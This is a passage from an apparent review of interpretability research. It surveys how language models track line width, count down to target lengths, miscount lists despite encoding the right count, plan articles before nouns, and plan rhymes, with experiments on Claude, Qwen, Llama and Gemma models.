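| Trained only on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training the helix nearly halved the error, which is strong evidence that the helix is related to the task. But a messy helix can't be the main cause of the original model's mistakes. Training on line breaks reduced the error more while hardly changing the helix, and copying the helix from either trained model into the original reduced the error only to 12.9. The training must also have changed something outside those three directions. The original model may also have had trouble working out the line width, since it did worst when it had seen only one to three earlier lines.

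Both studies focus on the count, so most of the evidence for boundary heads still comes from Haiku, though Todd and colleagues point to related helical circuitry in a countdown task.

### Other ordered quantities

Gurnee and colleagues saw similar rippled curves in Haiku for the rows and columns of a table. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined table positions, bracket depth, indentation and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. They looked for heads that rearrange these representations by comparing the distances between points before and after applying each head's query weights. A score of 0 means the relative distances stay the same. The highest score for indentation was 0.80 in Qwen and at most 0.33 in the Gemma models. Qwen's heads kept the indentation levels in order, but they did not preserve the order of the points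 for the size of numbers.

These results only partly extend the account. For bracket depth, one direction accounted for over 90% of the variation, which Bassi and Tomar treat as matching Haiku's curve. But in the Gemma layer they show, depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 was clearly separate, so the model may mostly be marking whether it is inside any brackets. Their patching experiments measured how well a probe could still read each quantity, so they don't establish whether the model's output depends on it.

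A model can also represent a quantity on a curve without using the curve's shape. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The model represents the numbers on a curve, but the comparison relies mostly on a single straight direction for each number. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two lie along nearly perpendicular directions. Twelve MLP neurons across two layers then compute which is larger, some of them only for particular ranges. Moving the activations within the plane spanned by these two directions changed the model's answer as predicted.

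This resembles Haiku's final step, in which the remaining space and the word's length are also represented in perpendicular directions. The tasks may need different geometry because finding the larger number only requires knowing which side of a boundary the pair falls on, whereas a boundary head has to respond to a particular distance between the count and the width.

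## Counting words, list items and letters

To write a sentence of exactly ten words, a model has to track its position and compare it with a limit, as it does for line breaks, although here the prompt can state the limit. Models do this well, but they are much less reliable at reporting a count, such as the number of items in a list or of "r"s in "strawberry". Several studies from 2026 found the correct number in the activations of models that then gave a wrong answer.

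### Counting down to a stated length

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." For targets below 11 words, almost every sentence had exactly the right length. For 24-word targets, the median error was less than four words.

To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers paired prompts that asked for sentences ending in the same word, such as "telescope", but with different lengths, such as seven and ten words. They kept only pairs where the model wrote the same first six words for both prompts. The seventh word should then be "telescope" only in the seven-word sentence. They stopped the ten-word sentence after six words, copied in activations from the seven-word prompt one layer at a time, and measured the logit of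 "telescope".

Copying at "-word", the token after the number, sharply raised the logit of "telescope" from about layer 4, so the model must have moved the length to this token by then. The effect almost disappeared after layer 18. Later layers may still contain the length at that position, but the model no longer uses it there.

Attention heads in layer 18 must therefore carry the target length from "-word" to the sentence in progress. Only three heads, which Dunefsky and colleagues call countdown heads, had an output noticeably above zero. Head 18.28 is most active fairly early in the sentence, head 18.24 becomes active around the middle, and head 18.30 peaks at the end. Their combined output rises smoothly and is highest just before the target length, whether the target is short or long. The patching is good evidence that layer 18 matters, but the roles of the individual heads are inferred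 from the size of their outputs. The researchers did not remove the heads to see whether sentences then ran too long.

### Lengths the model has to infer

A target length can also come from a pattern. If a text lists the random strings "1HjFKS35uS" and "WAZkGuTMAK", each with ten characters, the next string will probably have ten as well. Llama predicts the end of such a string at about the right place. Dunefsky and colleagues suspected that the model stores each string's length at its closing mark, and tested this as follows:

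1. They gave the model two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third of the same length.
2. They ran a separate prompt with two strings of 10 to 24 characters and saved the activations at the closing marks.
3. They copied these activations over the ones at the closing marks of the two long strings.
4. They recorded the first point in the third string at which a closing mark became the most likely next token.

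The model now predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. It was almost as accurate as when its input contained the short strings themselves, even though the input still contained two long ones. The activations at the closing marks are therefore enough to determine the length the model predicts.

The researchers then compared stated and inferred lengths. All three countdown heads match their queries against the same keys, so the team collected those keys at "-word" and at the closing marks of random strings and DNA sequences. For each length in one kind of prompt, they found the most similar key in another kind. The paired lengths fell close to a straight line, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97. The slope converts between the units in which the prompts measure length, such as words and characters.

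This comparison shows that the model represents the lengths in a similar form. Copying a stated length onto a closing mark would better test whether the heads treat the two alike. The heads' keys and queries also lie on matching curves, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-break circuit, so models from two companies seem to have learned much the same method.

### Countdowns in ordinary text

To look for other uses, Dunefsky and colleagues built probes for particular distances from the end of a sentence. They averaged layer 18's attention output at, say, two words before the end, and subtracted the average at all other positions. They ran the probes on 10,000 samples from a large text collection and on 5,000 chatbot conversations. Many of the strongest responses came near the end of something with a predictable length:

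| Text | Where the length comes from |
|---|---|
| Tweets quoted in news articles | The usual limit of 280 characters |
| SHA-256 hashes, which are codes computed from data | The label "sha256", which implies 64 characters |
| DNA sequences | Earlier sequences in the same text |
| Cells in a table made of plain characters | The row above |
| A series of coin tosses | A number stated earlier in the reply |
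| A rounded number | The number of digits requested |

The tweets are a hard case because nothing in the text marked where they began. The model had to identify the text as a tweet before it could determine the limit. The probes also responded throughout a haiku, most strongly at the end of its second line.

These examples show the range of the countdown signal but not how common it is, because a language model sorted the results and the researchers then chose the interesting ones. They also didn't intervene on these texts, but the DNA examples led them to the experiments on repeated strings, where patching confirmed that the model uses the inferred length.

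*How Much is Left?* (2026) reports a related signal in answers with no set length. On school maths problems, a linear probe on Qwen3-32B predicted how many tokens remained with an average error of 33, compared with 86 for a constant guess. Some of this information may come from the question alone. In one comparison, the prompt's length and wording accounted for about half of a similar probe's advantage.

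### How far models can count

A model using a countdown only has to decide whether to stop yet, and a small error often does no harm, but reporting a count requires one exact number. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models how many items were in a string of identical items. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. The median capacity was 50 items and the maximum was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89.

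Accuracy drops sharply, typically from above 80% to below 20% over a range equal to a tenth of the model's capacity. How high a model can count also depends on the symbols used. One leading model could count 89 copies of the letter "a" separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs. A model that counted items regardless of how they were written would do equally well on both.

Many errors beyond the limit are round numbers or differ from the right answer by a round amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 wrong answers. It made the same mistake in 31 of 62 wrong answers when asked to spell the number out in words, so the error doesn't come from writing the final digits. However, the model reasons before it answers and may have made the error during that reasoning.

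### A correct count behind a wrong answer

Smaller open models can miscount a dozen items or fewer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on completing prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1, whatever the word.

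Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five Llama and Qwen models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. The two largest Qwen models answered correctly but missed the change when "banana" replaced the fifth or sixth word.

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. Qwen2.5-32B counted lists of ten common words correctly every time, but lists of eleven only 5% of the time. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, asked questions such as how many cats a passage mentioned when it also mentioned other animals.

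In all four studies, probes recovered the count much more reliably than the models reported it:

| Study | Task | Count read by a probe | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Letters in a word, Qwen2.5-3B | Over 80% correct at the end of the word | Near 33% |
| Venkatesh | Ten copies of a word, Llama-3.2-1B | R² above 0.99 | None |
| Ait Hou and colleagues | Common words in a list, seven models | 92–98% correct | 30–89% |
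| Garcia | Animals in a passage, Qwen3-8B | 99% correct | 14%, choosing among digits only |

Even on lists that a model had miscounted, Ait Hou and colleagues' probes recovered the true count 85 to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

But a probe that predicts the count may be relying on the prompt's length. In a list of repeated words, each extra word makes the prompt one token longer, so the count can be predicted from the position of the last token. Venkatesh trained the probes on only 13 such prompts, and can't tell whether they detect count or position. Dai and Fan separated count from length by mixing the target item with varying numbers of other items. In six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the count and the total length were readable along nearly perpendicular directions. In three of them, a probe recovered the exact count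 more often than the model reported it. The gap between what probes recover and what models report is therefore real in some models, but may be smaller than the studies of simple lists suggest.

A probe can also reach a high R² when a model's activations encode only an approximate count, without clearly separating neighboring numbers such as six and seven. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered short records through a long passage and asked models to count them. In Qwen3-8B, a probe predicted each record's running number with an R² of 0.91, but assigning each record to the number with the nearest average activation gave the right number only 46% of the time.

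Being able to read a count from a model also doesn't mean that the model has a counter it can extend indefinitely. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of up to ten items. It predicted about ten for every longer list and never gave the right number.

### Why the count doesn't become the answer

Garcia argues that the model has the count but the output can't read it. The logit for a digit d is the product of the final residual stream h and a learned vector w_d. If the stream contains the count c along a direction u, the count's contribution to that logit is

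c (w_d · u)

The count can select a digit only if this product differs between digits. For example, if w_d · u equals d, and other parts of the stream subtract d²/2, then a count of 3 gives the digits 2, 3 and 4 scores of 4, 4.5 and 4. But if u is perpendicular to every w_d, changing the count changes none of the logits. In the models Garcia tested, the average cosine similarity between the count direction and the number vectors was at most 0.032 at any layer, about what random directions would give. It was about 0.1 for a feature that the models do output. In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues also attribute failures in single-digit counting to this final step.

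Retraining only the nine digit vectors of Qwen3-8B raised accuracy on the animal questions from 14% to 61% when the model had to choose a digit. When it could write any token, accuracy was zero because tokens such as spaces and newlines outranked the digits. Retraining a small set of attention weights worked better, giving 83% accuracy in free writing on a mixture of counting and addition tasks. Garcia concludes that part of the fault lies in how attention carries the count towards the output. The improvement doesn't prove this, since training on counting questions can also teach a model a new way to count.

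Another explanation is that later layers override a correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, Datta and colleagues found that the last layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer, 1, by about 30 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B the last layer's effect was about 7 points, nearly all of it from the MLP. These figures come only from prompts the models got wrong, so the wrong answer had to become the most probable at some layer. The probe also became less accurate between the end of the word and the end of the prompt, so some of the information may never have reached the last layers.

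If an MLP overrides the right answer, removing its contribution should bring that answer back. Venkatesh identified the MLP that seemed to write the wrong number in each model that failed. When that MLP's output in Llama-3.2-3B was replaced with its average on lists of different words, the model counted lists of 8, 9 and 11 words correctly and was off by one for lists of 10, 12 and 15. In Llama-3.2-1B, setting the corresponding MLP's output to zero never produced the right answer. The model still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words, and its answer for longer lists changed from 8 to 16.

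The 3B model also counted correctly when commas, newlines or vertical bars separated the words. With these separators, the same MLP suppressed the wrong answer instead of promoting it. The MLP seems to have learned to respond to runs of words separated only by spaces. The 1B model still answered 8 with every separator Venkatesh used, but it could count ten copies of the digit 1.

Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that miscounting has several causes. Qwen and Gemma 2 27B often gave an even number for a list with an odd number of items, for example 12 for 11. OLMo 2 32B favoured a few mid-sized numbers, and 99% of Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers for lists of common words were too low. All seven models did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, although the strings had about four times as many tokens per item. This suggests that breaking words into many tokens did not cause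 the errors.

The even-number error has different causes in different models. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late MLP, which corrected about 20% of the odd-length errors in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma. Even in Qwen, the change spoiled more answers (182) than it fixed (84). The evidence therefore supports suppression as the main explanation for miscounting in some models, such as Llama-3.2-3B, but not in models generally.

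### Editing the count

If the model uses the direction a probe has found, moving the activations along it should change the answer by a predictable amount. Dai and Fan tried this in their six open models, and also copied whole activations from one sequence to another:

| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The count direction at the last token of the prompt | Almost no effect in any model |
| The count direction at every item, from the middle layers on | The answer moved in three of six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit added |
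| All activations at the last 8 to 12 items, from an early layer on | The model continued from the copied count in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b |

Most of the probe studies read the count at or near the end of the prompt, where the first result suggests it may have no influence on the answer. In the three models that responded, the count that influences the answer is spread over the items, and the model's middle layers read it from them. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, likewise found that individual items carry a running count that researchers can extract and transfer to another context.

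When a sequence exceeded a model's counting capacity, the edits to the items had little effect, and no probe recovered the exact count. In the earliest layer tested, the probe's estimate still rose with the true count, though more slowly than for shorter sequences. In the last layer, it fell as the count rose. So on long sequences, the models no longer had an exact count to pass on or suppress.

Other attempts at steering also gave mixed results. Shan and colleagues edited the count direction at the last record in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, using ten passages per model with three records each, but found no layer at which this reliably moved the answer up or down. Ait Hou and colleagues shifted the residual stream towards its average for the right count, which corrected 28 to 43% of the odd-length errors in three models. But the shift also lowered Gemma's accuracy on lists it had previously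 counted correctly from 100% to 35%.

### Writing out the steps

The simplest remedy is to have the model list the items before it gives the number. When Ait Hou and colleagues had models do this, Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B were right at least 97% of the time, for both odd and even lengths. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) argue that this helps because the model has limited depth, and that a transformer counts across its layers and loses precision as the count grows. They therefore split a large count into smaller, independent ones.

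Shan and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B answers directly, some attention heads at the final position attend to many records at once. When it reasons first, heads attend to one record at a time as the model writes each one down. The activations at the written items also separate the numbers much better than those at the original records. The same nearest-average test identified an item's number 98% of the time.

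The researchers tested whether the model uses these activations to keep its place in the list. While the model listed records without numbering them, they copied the activations from one item onto the item before it. If the model relied on these activations, copying those of the sixth item onto the fifth should make it skip the sixth record and write the seventh next. The model skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials for Qwen and 21 of 30 for Gemma, compared with none for Qwen and two for Gemma when each item kept its own activations. It then continued from the new place in almost every case. The copied activations also contain the record's content, so the model may be finding its place partly from the content of the last record instead of by counting.

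Once the list was complete, the model relied on it for the final number. Erasing the activations at the original records left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Erasing the written list reduced accuracy to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma. The model can still leave a record off the list, especially in a long passage. With five records, Gemma 4 E4B's accuracy after reasoning fell from 100% in passages of about 1,000 tokens to 43% in passages of 20,000.

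It is less clear whether reasoning recovers a count the model already has or creates one. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models one letter per turn and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. A model could solve this by keeping a single running difference

z_i = z_{i−1} + x_i

where x_i is 1 for one letter, −1 for the other and 0 for anything else. Every letter would then have the same influence on the answer. In direct answers, the last few letters had far more influence than the rest, and in most conditions the models' probabilities were no better than an even guess. After reasoning, the letters had nearly equal influence. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models went back over the letters and counted them again.

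Xue and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning builds a count that direct answers lack. They didn't probe for the running difference, so the models may have tracked it without using it. But an answer based on an accurate running difference would not favour the latest letters. Their task also differs from counting a list, because the model has to combine evidence for and against over many turns.

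Recounting requires the model to know which items it has already counted. A model that copies out "apple, table, window" can find its place by the last word it wrote, but a note made halfway through a row of identical letters doesn't show which one to count next. This may explain why reasoning helps so little when the items are identical. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the models typically used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

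## Choosing "a" or "an" before an unwritten noun

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to write "an" before the noun. "A bookkeeper" would also fit, so the model has no good basis for choosing "an" unless it has already selected a noun that begins with a vowel. Hanna and Ameisen used sentences like this to test whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead.

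### What counts as planning

By their definition, a model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later.
2. **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

In the example, a representation of "accountant" must lead the model to write both "accountant" and the "an" before it. A representation can lead the model to write a word without affecting the word before it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably doesn't cause the "is".

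Reading a future word from a model's activations satisfies neither condition, because both are about what the representation causes. In the story experiment described earlier, copying the probed activations rarely changed the animal. The sentences also did little to prepare for it, since "a small, curious" fits many animals besides "fox". *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports a similar result for rhyming couplets in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. The coming rhyme could be read from the activations at the line break, but replacing those activations had almost no effect on the rhyme.

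### Planning and improvising in code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) proposed a related definition of planning for individual features. The feature must promote a token that appears later in the output. Suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. They call it improvisation if a feature affects the later token only at the step just before that token.

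This definition requires the earlier words to change, but it doesn't require the change to suit the planned word. Taken literally, it also excludes "an accountant", because no token separates the article from the noun. Nainani and colleagues, however, say their criteria work at any distance.

They tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B on 60 short Python problems that it could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. Some cases were ambiguous because the later token already appeared in the prompt, or because suppressing the feature produced nonsense. The model also improvised the one rhyming couplet they tested.

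One problem required a function that sorts pairs by their second item. The model wrote "sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])", and a feature promoting the "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket after "marks" and the program failed its test. This meets their criteria for planning, but closing the bracket also leaves nowhere to put the "1", so its disappearance may be a result of the changed punctuation rather than separate evidence of a plan.

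Another example is harder to accept. When the model wrote a formula for tetrahedral numbers, the researchers traced a plan for the "2" in it to a feature at the word "find". The prompt reads "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", and a model can't use later tokens when it processes "find". So that feature can't have been a response to the request for tetrahedral numbers, even if suppressing it affects the answer.

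The base model, which had not been instruction-tuned, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign. Suppressing the minus-sign features made the model produce the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists, for example by helping the model choose between competing plans.

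### Which models write "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's article task has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 require "a" and 105 require "an". They put one completed example before each description to prompt the model to write an article. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they measured recall separately for each article, as the share of cases requiring that article in which the model writes it.

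A second task has 360 subtraction problems, such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Here the model has to write "is" before "1" and "are" before any larger number. All the models did well on the more common words, "a" and "are", but differed on the rarer ones:

| Size of Qwen-3 model | When "an" is correct | When "is" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Always writes "a" | Fails |
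| 4B | Sometimes writes "an" | Just below chance |
| 8B | Writes "an" more often than 4B | Always right |
| 14B | Right more than 80% of the time | Always right |

The smaller models can work out the later word, but they don't use it to choose the earlier one. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, producing "there are 1 dog". When they supplied the right article, every model gave the expected noun more than 60% of the time.

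### Changing the planned noun's features

In the attribution graph for Qwen-3 14B, features related to "accountant" are active at "is", the last token of the prompt. They feed into features that promote an article, which in turn raise the score of "an". Hanna and Ameisen then searched the dataset automatically for such planning features. A feature qualified if it was active at the last token and either promoted the expected noun (or its beginning) or had that noun in 5 of the 10 texts that activated it most.

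They set these features to zero on prompts where the model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing them lowered the probability of a correct "an", and multiplying them raised it considerably. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a".

As a control, they changed the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally hurt performance, but multiplying them by five didn't improve it. The multiplication test is more informative, because an arbitrary change is unlikely to make a model choose "an" correctly.

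Multiplying the planning features also helped the 4B and 8B models, which suggests they have a weaker version of the same mechanism. They had far fewer planning features active when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an". The two smallest models seldom had any active, while the 14B model had many in both cases.

The benefit appears mainly on "an" because "a" is the default. Suppose the request for an article gives "a" a score of 7 and "an" a score of 4, and the planning features add 4 to whichever article is correct. These numbers are invented, and the percentages consider only the two articles:

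| Planned noun | Planning features | Score of "a" | Score of "an" | Probability of the correct article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | Active | 7 | 8 | 73% |
| accountant | Set to zero | 7 | 4 | 5% |
| therapist | Active | 11 | 4 | 99.9% |
| therapist | Set to zero | 7 | 4 | 95% |

The features contribute equally in both cases, but removing them changes the choice only for "accountant". The multiplication test also had little to correct on "a", since it used only prompts the model had got wrong, and the smallest models never get "a" wrong. A correct "a" is therefore weak evidence of planning, even in a model that does plan.

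*We found an neuron in GPT-2*, an earlier study of a different model, reports the same preference for "a". GPT-2 Large made "an" its top prediction only 1,500 times in a collection of texts where the word occurred 12,000 times. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training may put little pressure on models to plan, because even if a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it before the model has to predict the noun.

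### Whether the effect needs a plan

Hanna and Ameisen consider a simpler explanation: the "accountant" features promote "an" directly because their output resembles the output vector for "an". If other features promoted both articles whenever one was needed, this resemblance could be enough to make the model choose "an". The GPT-2 study found a neuron that promotes "an" in this way, with output weights that align closely with the vector for "an". On one prompt, restoring that neuron's activation recovered half the difference between a context that called for "an apple" and one that called for "a lemon".

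To test this explanation, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while freezing all the others, so that only direct effects could reach the output. Zeroing the planning features then hurt performance less, and multiplying them by five hurt performance as often as it helped. This is good evidence that the resemblance can't account for the whole effect and that much of it passes through later features. The experiment blocks all the later features at once, so it can't identify which ones matter, but the graphs suggest that they are the ones that promote articles.

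The reply is less complete for other kinds of agreement. Direct effects were somewhat stronger for "is" and "are", and also stronger in a small test on Chinese measure words, which come between a number and a noun and must suit the noun. Across ten sentences, replacing the planned noun's features with those of another noun produced the expected measure word up to 52.2% of the time. With the other features frozen, the effect was about half as large. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so the noun's features may promote them directly.

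Hanna and Ameisen also activated the planning features while the models continued simple stories. The models often wrote the planned noun, but rarely put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence that the features don't promote the articles directly. It also limits the claim about backward planning, because the features seem to affect the article only when the context already calls for one.

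Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Writing "an" would then be like writing "R" as the first part of "Ralph", and the model would not need to reason backwards from the noun. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan when they write "there is 1 dog left", a phrase they are much less likely to store as a unit.

This makes it unlikely that stored phrases explain all their results, but "an accountant" could still be a stored phrase, because the evidence comes from a different task. Prompts where they supplied the wrong article give a better argument. The most accurate models still wrote the expected noun 30 to 40% of the time, so these models can produce the noun without the right article before it. Some common combinations may still be stored together.

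The mechanism also doesn't extend reliably to Spanish, where the models had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun. Recall of "la" never exceeded 60%, and changing the planning features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen think the main reason is that few such features were active, possibly because Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish.

### Steering the answer to a question

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea without transcoders in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose pairs of answers that need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". For each pair, they made a steering vector from the average difference between 13 questions that suggested one answer and 13 that suggested the other. They then added the vector at a single token near the end of a new question.

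Steering towards "heart" made that answer more common and shifted the article from "an" to "a". The article shifted in the predicted direction in all 23 models. Steering usually worked best at the last word of the question, but in Llama and Qwen models it worked best at the question mark when the question suited both answers. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering towards the other noun produced it much less often than asking a question that suggested it. The model may therefore represent the answer at several positions.

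These results extend to much smaller models than those that succeeded in Hanna and Ameisen's article task. The two studies may still be compatible, because they measured different things. Maar and colleagues looked for a change in how often each article appeared, which a model can show even if it still usually produces "a". They also found that steering on questions that suited both answers worked better after instruction tuning. Hanna and Ameisen found no consistent advantage from tuning, since the tuned Qwen-3 models did better on "is" but slightly worse on "an".

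The steering vector contains everything that differs between the two sets of questions, so it might change the article and the noun separately, or it might change only the article, which then makes a different noun more likely. Maar and colleagues tested the second possibility for verbs in Gemma 3 27B. They asked the model how many keys were left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and began its answer with "Now there". When they steered the question mark towards an answer of 1, the model wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone could not explain the change in the number.

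This is the experiment's clearest evidence that one intervention can affect both a later answer and the word before it, but it comes mainly from one question. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0% of the time. Steering in the other direction changed "is" to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the answer from 1 to 3. The vector may often have encoded singular or plural rather than a planned number.

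## Rhyming couplets and the word planned for the end of the line

A model has to plan only one word ahead to write "an accountant", but in a rhyming couplet, several words separate the start of the second line from its rhyme. A model could write most of that line without regard to the rhyme and then pick a last word that fits, or it could choose the last word first and write the line to lead up to it. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the last word first. Three 2026 studies of open models seem to disagree about whether other models do the same.

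### "Rabbit" before the second line begins

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", choosing the most likely token at each step. Important parts of the attribution graph were at the line break after "grab it", before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the graph to show improvisation, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the last moment to promote "rabbit".

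The graph suggests these steps:

1. Features active at "it" activate features for words that rhyme with it.
2. The rhyme features activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break.
3. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features activate other features that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

The "rabbit" features might have been active because the first line is about carrots, but that wouldn't explain the "habit" features. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

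The suppression also changed the words before the last one, since "like a starving" can lead naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit". In a second attribution graph, for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features activated features that are active before comparisons, and these promoted "like". The "rabbit" features therefore meet both conditions for planning in the previous section, because they influence a later word and the words that prepare for it. When the researchers had Haiku write the whole line again, 500 times for each intervention, the line's structure changed to suit the new ending.

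To find out where the plan takes effect, they steered at one token at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and activating a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. Only steering at the line break changed the last word. If the feature simply promoted the word "green", it should work best just before the end of the line. It had no effect there, so it must work through later components that read from the line break.

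The researchers then injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". If the features had only set a topic, the word could have appeared anywhere in the line.

This experiment shows that Haiku can use such a representation when researchers supply one, but not how often it forms one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Haiku may not have planned in the others, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

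Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the carrot couplet test on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit and a habit. The describing model could have guessed both from traces of the first line in the activation, so the description alone is weak evidence of a plan.

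The researchers therefore edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to Opus's activation at the line break. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation had no effect on Opus, but consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku. The researchers suggest that Opus's plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may not survive the conversion into words and back.

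### Three studies of open models

The open-model studies used different methods and reached conclusions that are hard to reconcile at first sight:

| Study | Models | Material | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | 1,050 first lines in ten rhyme families | All of them plan, though small ones do so less |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models, 0.6 to 14 billion | 985 first lines on 43 topics | Larger models carry the rhyme forward but seldom shape the line towards it |
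| Ma and Rui | 14 Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | 1,200 couplets for probes, five pairs of prompts for patching | Only Gemma-3-27B uses rhyme information at the line break |

All three used first lines written by language models. Hanna and Ameisen did so to avoid couplets that the models had memorised.

### Last word or line break

Maar and colleagues made steering vectors for 20 pairs of rhyme families, using the same method as for their noun pairs and 85 first lines for each rhyme. One vector, for instance, was meant to turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain". They added each vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and kept the combination of layer and token that worked best for each model. They then generated 50 second lines for each of 20 new first lines per family.

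Steering at the last word worked in every model. The new rhyme generally appeared about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering, but steering was much less successful in the models that were worst at rhyming, such as the base version of Gemma 3 1B.

This is weaker evidence of planning than the Haiku result. Any model that rhymes has to use the last word of the first line at some point, so changing how the model represents that word should change the rhyme even if it improvises. Steering at that word usually worked best in the lower layers, where it has much the same effect as replacing "sick" with "pain" in the prompt. The line break is a stricter test because it contains no rhyming word, so an effect there means the model has already moved information about the rhyme to that token.

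At the line break, Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Even in these models, it was slightly smaller than at the last word of the first line. They suspect that some information about the rhyme reaches the second line directly from that word, without passing through the line break.

Ma and Rui reached a similar result by copying activations between prompts. They paired first lines that ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear" or "doom" and "dread". They also supplied the first few words of the second line, so that it began the same way in both prompts. They generated 20 completions for each of the five pairs. The table shows how often the line took on the other prompt's rhyme when they replaced the activations at every layer of one token:

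| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
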